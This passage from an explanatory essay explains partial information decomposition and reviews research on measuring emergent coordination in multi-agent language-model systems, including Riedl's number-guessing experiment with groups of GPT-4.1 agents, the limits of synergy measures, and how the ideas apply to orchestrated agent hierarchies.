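Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. The information each source provides on its own is its unique part plus the redundant part, so I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁ and I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂.

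| Case | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the same bit, which is the outcome | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| The outcome is agent 1's bit, and agent 2's is unrelated | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to agent 1 |
| The outcome is the exclusive-or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

If no part can be negative, the equations allow only these answers. The last case is as synergistic as possible, yet one line of code produces it, and anyone who sees the code and both bits can explain every outcome. Finding synergy in a group of agents would therefore show that an investigator has to consider the agents together, but not that a full trace leaves something unexplained.

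### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. The agents played a game that psychologists had developed for people. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

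Agents that all follow the same strategy usually fail. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137. If everyone guesses 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If everyone then guesses 14, it is 140, which is too high. The group could win if seven agents guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but nobody assigns those roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- Plain: the rules, with advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
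- Persona: the same text, plus a description of an invented person for each agent to play.
- Theory of mind: a persona, plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

For each round, Riedl recorded how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the target, and how far the group's total was from the target. The main analysis reduced each number to "high" or "low", because a game has too few rounds for finer categories.

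One test, the practical criterion, asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents do separately:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round *t* and Xₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s deviation. A positive score indicates synergy, but a negative score is inconclusive because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. If all ten agents had the same bit and it perfectly predicted the group's next error, S could be as low as 1 − 10 = −9.

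Another test, emergence capacity, measures the synergy between two agents, meaning the information about their next guesses that their current guesses provide only when taken together. The score is the median over all 45 pairs. A third test measures whether three agents predict the group's next error better than the best pair among them. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled versions of the same games.

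### What the tests found

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. But a test that combined all the groups was highly significant, and after a correction for bias the typical score was above zero with each prompt. The evidence on this criterion therefore applies to the groups as a whole and can't identify particular groups as emergent.

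Emergence capacity was significant in 32 per cent of groups, but the result for each prompt depended heavily on the method. The last two columns below show results with guesses sorted into three categories instead of two, one after removing steady trends over time and the other after removing the behaviour expected from a naive agent that always guesses the midpoint.

| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy, two categories | p-value, trends removed | p-value, naive behaviour removed |
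|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 44% | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Theory of mind | 18% | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the last column the stricter test and concludes that only the theory-of-mind groups had synergy beyond what independent responses to the feedback would produce. This is reasonable, because agents that follow the same feedback can look coordinated without taking one another into account. But the result reverses when the baseline changes, so it needs independent replication.

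The theory-of-mind groups were also the only ones in which sets of three agents carried significant information about the group's next error. Three agents predicted it no better than the best pair, so agents seem to have coordinated in pairs. Agents with personas were more likely to keep stable habits, such as always guessing low, and the theory-of-mind instruction strengthened this tendency. However, that instruction told agents to consider who might be guessing higher or lower and to adapt, so some of the complementary behaviour may just be agents doing what the prompt said.

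The three prompts did not lead to significantly different success rates, so Riedl examined whether synergy and redundancy predicted which groups won. Groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop patterns, so this analysis used only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23 per cent of groups that finished earlier. Neither quantity predicted success alone, but groups with more of both were more likely to win (interaction of 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl's explanation is that a group needs redundancy to aim for the same target and synergy to contribute different amounts. In the example above, all ten agents must choose numbers close to 13.7, but not all the same number.

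Riedl did not set the levels of synergy and redundancy directly, so this is a correlation. Riedl also estimated how much the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy, and that effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

Four other models played the game, with 100 groups per prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 won between 51 and 75 per cent of games and showed signs of synergy on at least some tests. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14 per cent. Qwen3's agents often reasoned in circles because they could not reconcile the feedback with their own guesses, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

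### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They object that researchers use "synergy" for interactions inside a model, gains from adding agents and the benefits of working with people, but have no common criterion for comparing these claims. They also want to avoid a problem with the "emergent abilities" of large models, some of which may appear sudden only because of how researchers score them.

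The proposal would make claims more precise. When ten agents beat one, the gain might come from having ten chances to find the same answer, which is redundancy, or from combining facts that no single agent has in full, which is synergy. A higher score alone doesn't show which happened. But researchers don't yet agree on how to measure synergy, and a shared definition of emergence is useful only if they do.

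The equations for two sources contain four unknown parts and only three known quantities, so someone has to define one of the parts. Liardi and colleagues compare 19 measures and find no consensus. A simple one, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' own amounts:

Red = min{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }

Suppose two agents don't interact, and each holds an independent random bit that it keeps in the next round. Each agent's current bit gives 1 bit of information about the pair's next state, and the two together give 2. MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy, which leaves 1 bit of synergy even though the agents don't interact. Thirteen of the 19 measures give no redundancy, which leaves 1 bit of unique information for each agent and no synergy.

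This matters for Riedl's experiment because emergence capacity has this form, with two agents' present guesses predicting their joint next guesses. The main analysis used Williams and Beer's original measure, and the checks used MMI. Both give the first answer, but Liardi and colleagues place the two measures in the same small cluster, so their agreement is weak support. The position paper recommends a second measure from a different family.

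Comparing with shuffled games may not solve the problem. For the bias-corrected scores, Riedl shuffled short blocks of rounds for all the agents together, which also broke up each agent's habits. An agent with a lasting habit could therefore raise the score above the shuffled level without coordinating with anyone. Removing trends and naive behaviour helps, but other habits might remain.

The measures that find redundancy in this case also have a defence. The next state of the pair is one of four possibilities, which a researcher could rename A, B, C and D. Nothing in the renamed outcome shows which half came from which agent, and a purely statistical measure should not depend on names. Some of this conflict is permanent. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can always have all three of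 these properties:

- No part is negative.
- Renaming the outcomes changes nothing.
- The information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other once the first is known.

Ordinary mutual information has all three.

### Few rounds and many possible parts

Small samples make unrelated variables look connected. If two variables have *a* and *b* possible values and there are N observations, a standard approximation for the average overestimate of their mutual information is

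(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

If each agent's guess is either high or low, a pair of agents has four possible present states and four possible next states. With ten observations, the formula gives a bias of 3 × 3 / (20 × 0.693), or about 0.65 bits, even if the agents guess at random. The pair's present state can reveal at most 2 bits about its next state. Riedl's shuffling and smoothing are meant to remove this bias, but the corrected estimate is still noisy.

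The problem gets much worse with larger groups, because a full decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Researchers therefore usually measure only pairs or triplets, so they can miss information that only a larger set of agents carries.

The answer also depends on what counts as a part. If an investigator treats the two agents in the exclusive-or example as one component, that component has 1 bit of information and there is no synergy. In the battery run, the investigator would have to decide whether B and its two readers are one part or three. The investigator also chooses the target and the interval between observations.

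Riedl and Rosas acknowledge these limits and ask researchers to report their choices, try alternatives and compare the results with a suitable baseline. They also argue that the decomposition is a useful vocabulary even when nobody can calculate it exactly. That argument is convincing, but it weakens their claim to offer a falsifiable test, because two researchers could share the vocabulary and still disagree about whether a group is emergent.

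### Which plan does the information carry?

An information decomposition does not describe what a group plans to do. If the rule in the two-agent example were reversed, so that the outcome was 1 when the bits matched, the group would do the opposite in every case, but the decomposition would still be 1 bit of synergy and nothing else. Similarly, we cannot tell from a synergy score for the guessing game which agents guessed high, or whether they did so because of a persona, an instruction or chance.

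The measures also describe many rounds or runs, so they can't explain why an orchestrator split one task in a particular way. Riedl and Rosas warn that correlations alone don't support causal claims, and that complex joint behaviour doesn't prove a complex joint mechanism produced it. They recommend interventions such as the one in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), which measured synergy between components inside single models. Riedl and Rosas report that disabling the most synergistic components harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did. The equivalent in a group of agents would be to disrupt the coordination between particular agents and see whether the group still succeeds.

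### From a guessing game to a hierarchy

An orchestrated system differs from the guessing game in almost every way that matters for these tests. The game's ten agents had the same task and could not communicate, so any roles had to develop through the feedback, whereas an orchestrator assigns roles openly. Its sub-agents may also act alike because they received similar instructions, and they may report only once, which leaves no series of rounds to analyse. If the orchestrator creates new sub-agents, the set of agents changes during the run.

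The guessing game shows that language models can develop some joint structure without a coordinator, although the evidence depends on the method used. It provides no evidence about how such structure would form, or whether it would help, when an orchestrator reads every report and writes the next instruction.

Information theory may be easier to apply to the messages in a hierarchy. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which a small model summarises documents for a larger one. The researchers estimated how much information each summary carried about its document by comparing the summary's probability given that document with its average probability given a range of documents. A summary that would suit any document equally well carries none. Summaries with more information per token generally led to better results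 from the larger model. On questions about medical records, enlarging the summarising model from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60 per cent, while enlarging the larger model from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by 12 per cent.

A developer could use this method to find that B's reports lose too much information, but a high score would not mean that a report is correct. For example, the datasheet reader's "200 cycles" carried a good deal of information about the sheet it had opened, even though that sheet was for the wrong battery.

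In a hierarchy, the amount of synergy also depends partly on how the orchestrator divides the task. When A looks up prices and B looks up cycle lives, nobody can calculate Y's cost per kilowatt-hour without both reports. If each sub-agent handled one battery instead, a single report would contain the answer for Y, and the information about that cost would change from partly synergistic to unique.
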